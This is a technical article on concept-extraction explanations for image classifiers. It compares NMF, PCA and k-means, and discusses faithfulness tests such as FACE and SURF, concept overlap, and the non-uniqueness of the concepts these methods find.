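Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore add a penalty to NMF for changing the network's predictions:

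½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q), with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0.

p contains the class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations, and q contains those it computes from the reconstruction. The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty depends on the head, NMF's usual update rules don't work, so Bhusal and colleagues use gradient descent and set any negative entries to zero after each step.

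The experiments compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT, using 25 concepts per class and only images the network had classified correctly. When ResNet-34 received activations rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts, it recognised only 40% of the train pictures. With FACE's concepts, it kept the correct label in every class. The table gives the average KL divergence for ImageNet, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, sorted by hair colour or hat).

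| Images and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

ICE had the smallest reconstruction error in all six settings but never the smallest divergence. This is good evidence that reconstructing activations accurately doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

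It is less clear that FACE does better because of the penalty. In a separate test on ImageNet with ResNet-34, Bhusal and colleagues varied λ over 45 orders of magnitude. The divergence was 0.302 for every value they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher for every larger value. At 10⁻²⁵ the penalty is practically absent, so in this test adding it never reduced the divergence it is meant to reduce. The starting point mattered much more. For the class "Golf", starting from a version of SVD instead of random numbers cut the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. However, replacing the KL term with the squared error in the logits raised the divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315, which suggests that the KL term does help. The penalty may also matter more for CelebA, where the researchers preferred a λ of 10⁵.

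Even with FACE, predictions from the reconstructed activations can differ noticeably from the original predictions. In the test that varied λ, the lowest average Σ|p − q| was 0.53, so on average about 27% of the probability moved between classes.

FACE also gives different explanations. For grey hair, CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. As support, they report that FACE scored higher than both other methods in every setting of their deletion and insertion tests. But those tests set codes to zero, which has its own problems, and the researchers haven't tested whether people understand the new concepts.

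A simpler way to deal with the residual at the penultimate layer is to report its contribution, e · w, next to the concepts' shares. Vielhaben and colleagues similarly treat the orthogonal complement as one more concept. *FaCT* (2025) instead proposes a new kind of network with concept-based explanations built in, but acknowledges this doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the concepts.

### What a zero code stands for

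Occlusion and deletion tests compare an input with a version in which one code is set to zero. In the example below, we remove the concept with the most responsibility from P2 = (6, 2).

| Method | Concept removed | Activations before | Activations after | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | (0, 0) | 10 |
| PCA | Eyes minus mouth | (6, 2) | (4, 4) | 6 |
| K-means | Centre of P1 and P2 | (4.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | 7.5 |

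A code of zero means a concept is absent in NMF but present in an average amount in PCA. In PCA, removing "eyes minus mouth" from P2 therefore raises the mouth activation from 2 to 4.

In k-means, every valid code contains exactly one 1, so a code of all zeros describes an input that belongs to no cluster. Its activations, (0, 0), aren't close to either centre. We could instead move P2 to the other centre, (1.5, 4.5), which lowers the logit by 9, or to the average of all inputs, (3, 3), which lowers it by 4.5. The same concept can have a responsibility of 7.5, 9 or 4.5, depending on which of these three replacements we choose.

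Removal can also produce activations that the network never produces itself. Suppose we replace the head in the small example with

2 × eyes − 1 × mouth + 10 × max(0, 1 − eyes).

The eyes neuron is at least 1 for all four inputs, so the new term is always zero and the logits don't change. But removing the NMF concept (3, 1) from P2 leaves (0, 0), where the new head gives 10, the same logit as before the removal. Occlusion therefore now gives the concept no responsibility, while gradient times code still gives it 10. The two heads agree on every real input, so the occlusion scores differ only because the heads give different logits at the artificial input (0, 0).

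Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise this as one of two objections to deletion tests. They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs so that explanations no longer revealed its reliance on undesirable features. The other objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others.

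A linear head does not behave unpredictably on unrealistic activations, because it treats them the same way as real ones. The objection is therefore much stronger for earlier layers and for tests that blank out pixels. The choice of baseline still matters with a linear head, as the three k-means values show.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two of several ways to make the removal of pixels more realistic. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images, to separate the importance of the missing content from the effect of unfamiliar input. ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead, and work on ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class.

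The equivalent for concepts is to replace a code with values from other real inputs and average the resulting logits. Kumar and Ahuja consider this kind of averaging more accurate than a fixed baseline, but computationally demanding. Replacing one code at a time can still create unrealistic combinations, such as a photograph with a lot of "tyre" and no "car".

### Credit between overlapping concepts

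Two concepts can overlap so much that the data barely distinguish them. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, show what this does to responsibility with two inputs, x₀ and x₁. The output and the two concepts are

y = x₀ + x₁, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁.

Joint attribution asks how y changes with one concept while the other stays fixed. The definitions give x₁ = 10(c₁ − c₀), and substituting this into y gives

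y = −9c₀ + 10c₁.

To raise c₀ by 1 without changing c₁, we have to raise x₀ by 1 and lower x₁ by 10, which lowers y by 9. This is why c₀ has a weight of −9, even though raising x₀ alone raises y.

Separate attribution ignores the other concept and makes the smallest change to the inputs that raises the chosen concept by 1. If r is the concept's reading vector and w contains the output's weights, the score is (r · w) / (r · r). This is 1 for c₀ and 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09 for c₁ (the paper prints 1.01). Both concepts now look important, and their scores are nearly equal.

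The joint weights are also very sensitive to small changes in the reading vectors. If we redefine c₁ as x₀ − 0.1x₁, its new reading vector has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the old one, but the joint formula becomes y = 11c₀ − 10c₁, with both signs flipped. The separate score for c₁ drops only to 0.89.

Separate attribution has the opposite weakness, because it can credit a concept that adds nothing. If y = x₀, joint attribution correctly gives c₀ a weight of 1 and c₁ a weight of 0, but separate attribution gives c₁ a score of 0.99 because c₁ is almost the same as c₀.

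Bai and colleagues prefer separate attribution, based on a test with photographs of 200 bird species and 112 labelled attributes, such as eye colour and bill shape. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by responsibility and counted how many of those present in the photograph were in the top 30. With Inception-V3, the top 30 included 98% of them under separate attribution and 31% under joint attribution. A random ranking would include about 27%.

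But a method scores well on this test by finding the attributes a bird has, whether or not the network used them. A perfect attribute detector that ignored the classifier would get the maximum score. The result does show that joint scores for 112 related concepts are nearly useless as a description of the picture.

Discovered dictionaries have a similar problem when two concept vectors are nearly parallel. Suppose NMF returns (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). An input with activations (1, 0) contains only the first concept, and one with activations (1, 0.1) contains only the second. The head in the small example gives these inputs logits of 2 and 1.9. Changing one activation by 0.1 therefore barely affects the prediction but moves all the responsibility from one concept to the other. Requiring non-negative codes, as NMF does, doesn't prevent this, but PCA does because its vectors are orthogonal.

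Scoring similar concepts as a group is the best remedy. In this example, the group's responsibility falls only from 2 to 1.9. The analyst loses the distinction between the two concepts, but their separate scores weren't a reliable way to distinguish them.

Scores can also differ because they measure different things. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) argues that TCAV measures how necessary a concept is for a prediction, while completeness measures how sufficient it is. For example, every cheetah belongs to the cat family, so "cat family" is necessary for "cheetah", but it is far from sufficient because most cats aren't cheetahs.

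The link to completeness holds exactly for a single concept that is either present or absent and a prediction with two outcomes. The link to TCAV needs much stronger assumptions. The proof uses the average derivative instead of the share of positive derivatives, and it applies to the last layer, with activation vectors scaled to length 1. To keep the error below 0.1, it also requires the network to predict the class only when the activations are within about three degrees of the class's weight vector. Real classifiers may not meet this condition, and the two scores can disagree. For example, the asphalt under police vans is "necessary" in Feng and colleagues' sense but had little importance by Ghorbani and colleagues' TCAV-based score.

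### Tests that random explanations can pass

Kumar and Ahuja use a strict definition of faithfulness, under which someone who has the explanation can work out the network's output. Testing this requires a rule for turning the explanation into an output. They found that every method they reviewed came with its own test, and that no one had compared the tests.

ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the network's head. ConceptSHAP's test does the same, but puts a small trained network between the concepts and the head. Kumar and Ahuja object that both tests are far too complicated for a person to follow. Neither test uses the importance scores, so wrong scores can't lower the result. Both tests also check only one class per image and ignore errors in the others.

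Their own measure, SURF, estimates the logit of a class by multiplying the amount of each concept by its importance and adding up the results:

ŷ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₖuₖ + b.

Each class has its own concepts and importances, and nothing needs training. SURF then reports two errors across all the classes. The first is the average absolute error in the logits, and the second is half the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1.

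Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 types of object. They first built a perfect explanation by giving each class one concept, the direction of its weight vector, and using the vector's length as the concept's importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomised the concepts too. In the table, the ICE and ConceptSHAP tests measure how often the explanation gives the same label as the network.

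| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF, error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

ICE's test can't detect random importance scores, though it is still a reasonable way to judge a concept dictionary. ConceptSHAP's test rates meaningless concepts far above perfect ones when its small network learns to match the original probabilities. SURF gives the expected results, but the check favours it because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's formula.

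Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to score seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. Graziani and colleagues' CDISCO uses singular vectors, Vielhaben and colleagues' MCD uses subspaces, and HU-MCD is a later version of MCD that finds the subspaces from image segments. The first row repeats the random explanation for comparison, although it had only one concept per class.

| Method | Same label as the network | Error in probabilities |
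|---|---|---|
| Random importances and concepts | 1.3% | 0.883 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT usually gives the right label, but its probabilities have almost the same error as those of a random explanation. ICE's error is 0.628, the same as if the network gave one class a probability of 1 and the explanation gave it 0.372.

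In a second task, recognising attributes of faces, only ICE, MCD and the sparse autoencoder did much better than guessing. In a third task, a transformer estimated people's ages. Explanations from the sparse autoencoder missed the transformer's estimates by 3.7 years on average, and those from CDISCO missed by 32.6 years. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts. Their improvement levelled off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest using this levelling-off to choose the number of concepts.

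They give two reasons for the poor scores. Most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe other images badly. Most methods also don't require the shares to add up to the logit. The methods that do require this rely on a residual that can't be shown to people as a concept, and SURF leaves this residual out.

The results are less of a problem for anyone who only wants to rank concepts. CRAFT would do badly on SURF even if it ranked every concept correctly, because its importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and aren't meant to add up to a logit. In the small example, P2 contains two units of (3, 1), each with an effect of 5, so SURF's formula correctly gives 10. Replacing the 5 with the Sobol index of 1 gives 2, although the ranking of the concepts stays the same.

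It is also debatable whether an explanation of "St Bernard" should predict the score for "St Bernard" on a photograph of a lemon. One argument in favour is that an explanation based on grass would predict a high score for any lawn, so it wouldn't show how the network distinguishes St Bernards from everything else.

The comparison also favours MCD and HU-MCD, because SURF's formula assigns a separate importance to every direction in their subspaces. SURF only works at the final layer, because its formula assumes that the concepts affect the logit linearly.

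### Checks to run

An analyst can catch many of these problems without a new method.

1. Compare all the class probabilities before and after rebuilding the activations, since the label can stay the same while the probabilities change a lot. At the penultimate layer, also report e · w for each input. For P4 in the one-concept example, this would put −6 next to the concept's 4.
2. Write down what a zero code means for the method, then repeat the scoring with another baseline, such as codes from other images. A ranking that changes with the baseline needs a reason for preferring one of them.
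3. Remove the same number of concepts at random. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* includes a control of this kind in its own deletion test. If random removal does as much damage as removing the top concepts, the test provides no support for the ranking.
4. Look for concept vectors with a high cosine similarity and for codes that rise and fall together. Score these concepts as a group as well as individually.
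5. If the scores are supposed to be contributions, add them up and compare the total with the logit, including for some images from other classes.
6. Randomise the importances, then the concept vectors, and make sure that the faithfulness score gets worse each time. Randomising the network's own weights is useful too. *Sparks of Explainability* recalls a 2018 finding that some explanation methods gave similar results for trained and randomised networks, and notes that explanations of a random network can still look plausible.

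## Why do the three methods give concept sets that contradict one another?

K-means, PCA and NMF can all describe the same activations fairly accurately and still disagree about which concepts an input contains. Some of these disagreements are only about detail, while others can't be reconciled. To tell which kind a disagreement is, we have to compare whole concept sets, each made up of a dictionary V and its codes U.

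### Detail or contradiction

Listing the concepts in a different order changes nothing. Nor does rescaling a concept vector, as long as its codes are rescaled to compensate.

One set can also subdivide another. With a single concept, NMF describes the small example using the vector (2, 2), and P1 to P4 contain 1, 2, 1 and 2 units of it. With two concepts, P1 and P2 contain 1 and 2 units of (3, 1), while P3 and P4 contain 1 and 2 units of (1, 3). Each input's two amounts add up to its amount of the single concept. The larger set has split a general "face" concept into one with more eyes and one with more mouth. ACE's clusters for wavy, calm and shiny water could subdivide a single "ocean" concept in the same way.

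Two concept sets are incompatible if no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, and they imply conflicting things about the same input that merging concepts can't reconcile. In the small example, every pair of the three methods produces incompatible sets.

In PCA, P2 and P4 contain opposite amounts of one concept, 2.83 and −2.83 of "eyes minus mouth", while in NMF they contain two different concepts. The input (4, 4) contains one unit of each NMF concept, yet its code on "eyes minus mouth" is 0, the same as for (0, 0), which contains neither. Merging NMF concepts can't produce a concept like "eyes minus mouth", because merged amounts add and never cancel.

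PCA and k-means give contradictory descriptions of P2. K-means gives P2 the code (1, 0), so it contains none of the second concept, but PCA gives it positive amounts of both components. NMF also gives P2 none of its second concept, but only because that fits best; the method allows a positive amount.

The conflict between k-means and NMF is easier to miss because their vectors point in the same directions. The k-means centres, (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5), are the NMF vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 3), multiplied by 1.5. But NMF describes the input (5, 7) as one unit of the first concept plus two units of the second. The input's squared distances from the k-means centres are 30.5 and 18.5, so k-means puts it in the second cluster and gives it none of the first concept.

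### What each constraint rules out

| Method | Codes | Concept vectors | What the method can't represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1, otherwise zeros | Any | Two concepts in one input, or different amounts of one concept |
| PCA | Any | Orthogonal | Concepts whose vectors overlap |
| NMF | No negative numbers | No negative numbers | A concept that lowers a neuron's activation |

NMF cannot express PCA's "eyes minus mouth" vector, (1, −1), because adding non-negative multiples of non-negative vectors never gives a negative entry.

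An analyst might hope to find a dictionary that satisfies both PCA and NMF. Such dictionaries exist, but they are very limited. Take two concept vectors, v and w, with no negative entries. Their dot product is

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_p w_p.

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product, the sum of the products of their entries at each neuron, is zero. If neither vector has negative entries, none of these products is negative, so they can't cancel and each must be zero. Non-negative vectors are therefore orthogonal only if no neuron has a non-zero entry in both.

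The NMF vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) share both neurons and are not orthogonal, since their dot product is 6. With two neurons, the only non-negative orthogonal directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the neurons themselves. In a larger layer, requiring concept vectors to be both non-negative and orthogonal would rule out superposition, because each neuron could belong to at most one concept. A neuron that responds to both fur and grass would have to be assigned to one of them.

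If the activations are non-negative and the analyst doesn't centre them, PCA will usually produce components with negative entries, which NMF forbids. The leading vector can always be written without negative entries, because replacing its entries with their absolute values can't reduce the sum of squares it captures. If that vector is positive at every neuron, as "eyes plus mouth" is, every other component must contain negative entries to be orthogonal to it.

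### One objective, different solutions

These conflicts may seem surprising, because the three methods are closely related mathematically. Ding, He and colleagues (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means*, which extends the conference paper *On the equivalence of nonnegative matrix factorization and spectral clustering* (2005), start by rewriting the k-means error. Let H be a matrix with one row per input and one column per cluster. If a cluster has m members, each member has the entry 1/√m in that cluster's column, and all other entries are zero. The k-means error is then

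E = Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖² − trace(HᵀAAᵀH),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is fixed, so k-means maximises the second. H has no negative entries, and its columns are orthogonal with length 1. In the small example, the squared activations add up to 100 and the best clusters give a trace of 90, which leaves the error of 10 that we found earlier.

If we allow negative entries in H but keep its columns orthogonal, the best solution comes from the eigenvectors of AAᵀ, which are the codes from uncentred PCA scaled to length 1. The trace rises to 80 + 20 = 100, so the error falls to zero.

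Ding, He and colleagues instead drop orthogonality and keep H ≥ 0. They first show that maximising the trace is the same as minimising ‖AAᵀ − HHᵀ‖² when the columns of H are orthogonal. Minimising this error without the orthogonality condition gives a version of NMF that factorises the table of dot products between inputs instead of the activations. In the small example, H = A is a perfect solution because A has two columns and no negative entries. P1 then has the codes 3 and 1, so it contains both concepts, whereas k-means and ordinary NMF give it only one.

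*K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (Ding and He, 2004) proves that, on centred data, the cluster memberships in k-means become principal components if we let them take any value. It also shows that the k-means error is at least the total variance minus the leading eigenvalues. For two clusters, this bound holds because the two centres lie on a line, and no line fits the data better than the one along the first component. In the small example, the bound is 28 − 20 = 8, and the k-means error is 10. The signs of the codes on "eyes minus mouth" give the right clusters, positive for P1 and P2 and negative for P3 and P4, but the codes also differ within each cluster.

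Ordinary NMF is also directly linked to k-means. Ding, He and colleagues prove that it becomes k-means if the columns of the codes U are orthogonal. The argument about disjoint neurons also applies to codes, so each input can then contain only one concept. The proof also requires each input's activations to add up to 1, and its codes to do the same. In the small example, the NMF codes already have orthogonal columns, but P1 contains one unit of a concept and P2 contains two, which k-means doesn't allow. After scaling, P1 and P2 both become (0.75, 0.25) and the two methods agree, but we no longer know how strong each concept is.

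Fel and colleagues describe this link in their 2023 paper but put the orthogonality constraint on V, the concept vectors, which groups the neurons rather than the inputs. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and non-negative, yet P2 contains six units of one and two of the other, so it isn't assigned to a single concept. To group the inputs, the constraint has to be on the codes. The slip may come from a difference in notation, because Ding, He and colleagues stack inputs as columns, which puts the codes in the second matrix of their factorisation.

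Methods with the same objective can find very different concepts even when their errors are almost equal. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) compares several methods on seven points with five coordinates each, using two concepts. SVD has a residual of 0.27940 and semi-NMF has one of 0.27944, so the fit gives no real reason to prefer either. But one SVD vector points almost directly away from the second k-means centre, with a cosine similarity of −0.98, while the matching semi-NMF vector points roughly towards it, with a similarity of 0.91.

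K-means puts the first three points in one cluster and the last four in the other. Ding, Li and Jordan consider semi-NMF to agree with k-means here, because each point's larger code is for the concept that matches its cluster. But the methods differ in how much of each concept they assign to a point. Semi-NMF assigns the seventh point 0.84 of its first concept, more than it assigns the first point (0.61) or the third (0.54), which are both in that concept's cluster. K-means assigns the seventh point none of it.

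Convex NMF builds its concept vectors as weighted averages of the data points, and they are much closer to the k-means centres than semi-NMF's are. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the distance is 0.08 for convex NMF and 0.53 for semi-NMF. Convex NMF's residual is a little larger, at 0.309.

### A share of a prediction depends on the whole dictionary

The three methods also divide P2's logit of 10 differently. Even a concept that appears in two dictionaries gets a different share in each.

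The input (5, 7) has a logit of 3, to which (3, 1) contributes 5 if the other concept is (1, 3). If (0, 1), a pure mouth concept, replaces (1, 3), then only (3, 1) has an eye component, and it takes 5/3 units of it to reach the input's eye value of 5. Those units contribute 8.33, and the mouth concept contributes −5.33. The contribution of (3, 1) has risen from 5 to 8.33, although the input, the head and the vector (3, 1) are unchanged.

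With a linear head, adding one unit of (3, 1) raises the logit by 5 whatever the other concepts are. But how many units of (3, 1) are used to represent an activation depends on the other concepts, because they determine how much of the activation is left to explain. So the concept's responsibility for a prediction is defined only relative to a dictionary, even though the effect of adding its vector depends only on the network.

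Accurate predictions aren't enough to identify the right dictionary. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) shows this with artificial data. Its dataset has six clusters of points arranged in a hexagon, and a model has to predict one of two labels for each point. A concept is a straight line that separates some clusters from the others, and there are 15 possible concepts. Predicting the labels accurately takes at least three concepts, and seven different combinations work.

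Brown and colleagues suggest showing an expert several concept sets and letting them choose the one that makes the most sense. With the best selection rules, 20 proposals included six of the seven valid combinations. Letting an expert choose is a sensible way to build a new model that people can understand, but it is less suitable for explaining an existing network, because the set that best matches the expert's expectations may not be the one the network uses.

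### Choices that add more conflict

Even with a single method, the analyst's choices can lead to incompatible sets.

Concept sets can differ because they come from different layers. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, trained a separate sparse autoencoder after each of the four main stages of a ResNet-50. The earlier stages mostly captured edges, colours and textures, and the last stage was best at predicting concepts that people had labelled. Layers can also have different numbers of neurons, so we often can't compare their concept vectors directly, only their codes for the same images. CRAFT's sub-concepts come from a new factorisation at an earlier layer, so their amounts need not add up to the amount of the original concept.

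**Number of concepts.** PCA's first two components stay the same when the analyst asks for a third, but k-means can regroup the points when k increases. In the small example, P1 and P3 are in different clusters when k = 2 but share a cluster when k = 3, so the three clusters aren't subdivisions of the original two.

If every crop shows a whole face, NMF can fit the activations without separating the eyes from the mouth. Averaging over positions can also change which concepts are found. Suppose half the positions in a picture have the activations of P2 and the other half those of P3. Assigning each position to the nearest of the earlier k-means centres finds both concepts. The average activation is (3.5, 2.5), which is closer to the first centre, so clustering the whole picture finds only the first concept. NMF gives consistent answers here because (3.5, 2.5) contains 1 and 0.5 units of its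 two concepts, which equal the average amounts over the positions.

The concepts a method finds depend on whether it is applied to one class or to all classes. Suppose the class being explained contains only P1 and P2. They differ by (3, 1), so PCA now returns that direction, which it couldn't return together with (1, 3) when applied to all four inputs. K-means with two centres now separates P1 and P2, which shared a cluster before. Fel and colleagues note that dictionaries for single classes, when combined, typically contain more vectors than the layer has neurons, so the whole collection can't be orthogonal even if each class's PCA vectors are.

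In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) instead applied NMF to all classes at once, extracting 3,000 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A new classifier built on these concepts was 79.0% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and used only 21 concepts per image on average. Accuracy rose with the number of concepts, so the researchers tried between 0.5 and 5 concepts per class.

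Their classifier also measures concepts differently from NMF, using the cosine similarity between an image's activations and each concept vector instead of the NMF codes. In the small example, P4 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (3, 1), although NMF gives it none of that concept. So an analyst can get conflicting descriptions of an input from the same dictionary.

### How much of one set does another contain?

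Sets can overlap without matching, and Rocchi and colleagues propose a measure of how much of one set another can reproduce. They define a dictionary's concept cone as every vector that non-negative amounts of its concepts can produce. In the small example, NMF's cone is the wedge between the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3). To compare two dictionaries, they rebuild each vector in the first from non-negative amounts of the vectors in the second, with a penalty that favours using only a few. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt vectors divided by that of the originals. A coverage of 1 means that the second dictionary's cone contains every vector in the first dictionary.

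Rocchi and colleagues tested how well SAE dictionaries contain the concepts of a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts labelled by people and then uses them to predict the class. They didn't compare k-means, PCA and NMF. They didn't assume the labelled concepts were complete, but they expected a good dictionary to contain them. As a check, they compared trained SAEs with random ones. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the labelled concepts' scores that a linear formula can predict from the SAE's codes.

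| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random SAEs had much higher coverage, but their codes were worse at predicting the labelled concepts. Rocchi and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the random vectors forming a wider cone, and warn against using coverage alone. Coverage also varied widely with the kind of SAE, from 0.25 to 0.73 across six kinds on the bird photographs with ResNet-50. Larger dictionaries and less sparse codes raised coverage, but made individual SAE vectors match individual labelled concepts less closely.

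The difference between reading and writing vectors may also help explain the low coverage of trained SAEs. The bottleneck model takes the dot product of its vectors with the activations, so they are reading vectors, while the SAE's dictionary contains writing vectors. In the small example, the reading vectors for the two NMF concepts point along (3, −1) and (−1, 3), outside the cone of the writing vectors. Without the sparsity penalty, a perfect dictionary would have a coverage of only 0.64.

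Two dictionaries can contain different concepts even when coverage is high. Rocchi and colleagues prove this with the vector (1, 0) and a pair of vectors tilted slightly above and below it. The pair can reproduce (1, 0) exactly, but neither of its vectors points in that direction.

We can apply the same measure, again without the penalty, to the dictionaries from the small example. NMF's cone has a coverage of 0.6 for the PCA components, because it contains "eyes plus mouth" but captures only a fifth of the squared length of "eyes minus mouth". PCA's cone has a coverage of 0.9 for the NMF vectors, but the sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, and reversing "eyes plus mouth" lowers this coverage to 0.1. Rocchi and colleagues include PCA in their framework because they say its codes are never negative. PCA codes can be negative, so coverage isn't a reliable way to compare PCA with other methods.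 For k-means and NMF, coverage is 1 in both directions, because their vectors differ only in length. Coverage ignores the codes, so it doesn't reflect the two methods' disagreement about (5, 7).

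## Does one method always return the same concepts?

Different methods disagree because they impose different restrictions, but even a single method can return different concepts when an analyst reruns it on the same activations. Take any k × k matrix R that has an inverse. Multiplying the codes by R and the dictionary by its inverse changes both without changing their product:

UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ).

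Some choices of R only reorder or rescale the concepts, which is harmless, but most mix them. In the small example, NMF returned the concept vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). If R has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the new concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new codes are the activations themselves. The head g receives only the product of the codes and concept vectors, so its predictions are the same with both dictionaries.

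A method's restrictions rule out most choices of R. The method returns the same concepts every time only if its restrictions rule out every R that mixes concepts and its algorithm reliably finds the best solution.

### Ties in PCA and bad starts in k-means

PCA requires orthogonal vectors of length 1, but rotating the vectors together preserves both properties. For example, rotating "eyes minus mouth" and "eyes plus mouth" by 45 degrees gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which fit the four inputs equally well. PCA chooses among these rotations by requiring the first component to have as much variance as possible. This determines each component's direction, except for its sign, unless two components have equal variance.

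In the square of animals from Crabbé and van der Schaar, with corners at (±1, ±1), the variance is 1 in every direction, so PCA's first component could separate cats from hoofed animals, separate tigers from zebras, or point anywhere in between. Exact ties in variance are rare in real activations, but near-ties, like the one between the second and third emotion components in the Gemma model, have a similar effect.

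K-means usually has a single best solution, but the algorithm can miss it if the starting centres are poorly chosen. Suppose the two centres start at P1 = (3, 1) and P4 = (2, 6). P2 and P3 are both closer to P1, so the clusters are {P1, P2, P3} and {P4}. The first centre moves to (3.33, 2), and no input changes cluster after that. The error is 14.67, compared with 10 for the best clusters. P3, which is mostly mouth, shares a concept with P1 and P2, which are mostly eyes.

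K-means ends at the higher error of 14.67 from four of the six possible pairs of starting points among the four inputs. With ten random starts of this kind, as many as Hawasly and colleagues used, the chance of missing the best clusters is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. With 25 clusters and thousands of rows, k-means can stop at many more suboptimal clusterings, and the analyst can't tell whether the lowest error found is the lowest possible.

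### A second exact solution for NMF

Restarting doesn't solve the problem for NMF, because different solutions can be equally good. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their codes have no negative entries, so this pair is as valid as (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both pairs have an error of zero. If the algorithm had started from (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would have stopped immediately.

Infinitely many other pairs of non-negative vectors fit the four inputs exactly. A pair fits if one vector's eyes value is at least three times its mouth value and the other's mouth value is at least three times its eyes value. The choice of pair affects how P2's logit of 10 is divided.

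| Concept vectors | Units in P2 | Shares of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 2 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 1.47 and 0.13 | 10.27 and −0.27 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6 and 2 | 12 and −2 |

In the first row, nothing in P2 counts against the class, but in the last row the mouth does. Removing the larger concept leaves (0, 0) in one case and (0, 2) in the other, so an experiment that edits "the same" concept also gives different results. Preferring sparsity doesn't determine which concepts to use, because preferring sparse codes selects (3, 1) and (1, 3), where each input contains one concept, while preferring sparse concept vectors selects (1, 0) and (0, 1).

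More data can remove this ambiguity. Suppose we add an eyes-only input, (4, 0), and a mouth-only input, (0, 5). NMF can't cancel mouth activation, so fitting (4, 0) exactly requires a concept vector with no mouth component. Likewise, fitting (0, 5) exactly requires one with no eyes component. With two concepts, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet both requirements. If the concept vectors were (3, 1) and (1, 3), their closest non-negative combination to (4, 0) would be (3.6, 1.2).

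The same reasoning works with more neurons and concepts. An exact factorisation is unique if each concept has a neuron that no other concept uses and an input that contains only that concept. Donoho and Stodden proved a similar guarantee in 2003 for images made of parts. They called the condition on neurons (pixels, in their case) separability, and they also required the data to include the parts in every combination. Inputs with a single concept aren't enough on their own, as the original four inputs show. P1 contains only (3, 1) and P3 contains only (1, 3), but both concepts use both neurons, so other solutions are still possible.

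An analyst can check both conditions in the U and V that NMF returns. Under superposition, the condition on neurons can't hold for every concept, because there are more concepts than neurons.

### When do the data allow only one answer?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general test for identifiability. It treats activations as the result of a two-stage process. A probability distribution first determines how much of each concept an input contains, and a mixing rule then turns those amounts into activations. The analyst sees only the activations and has to make assumptions about both stages.

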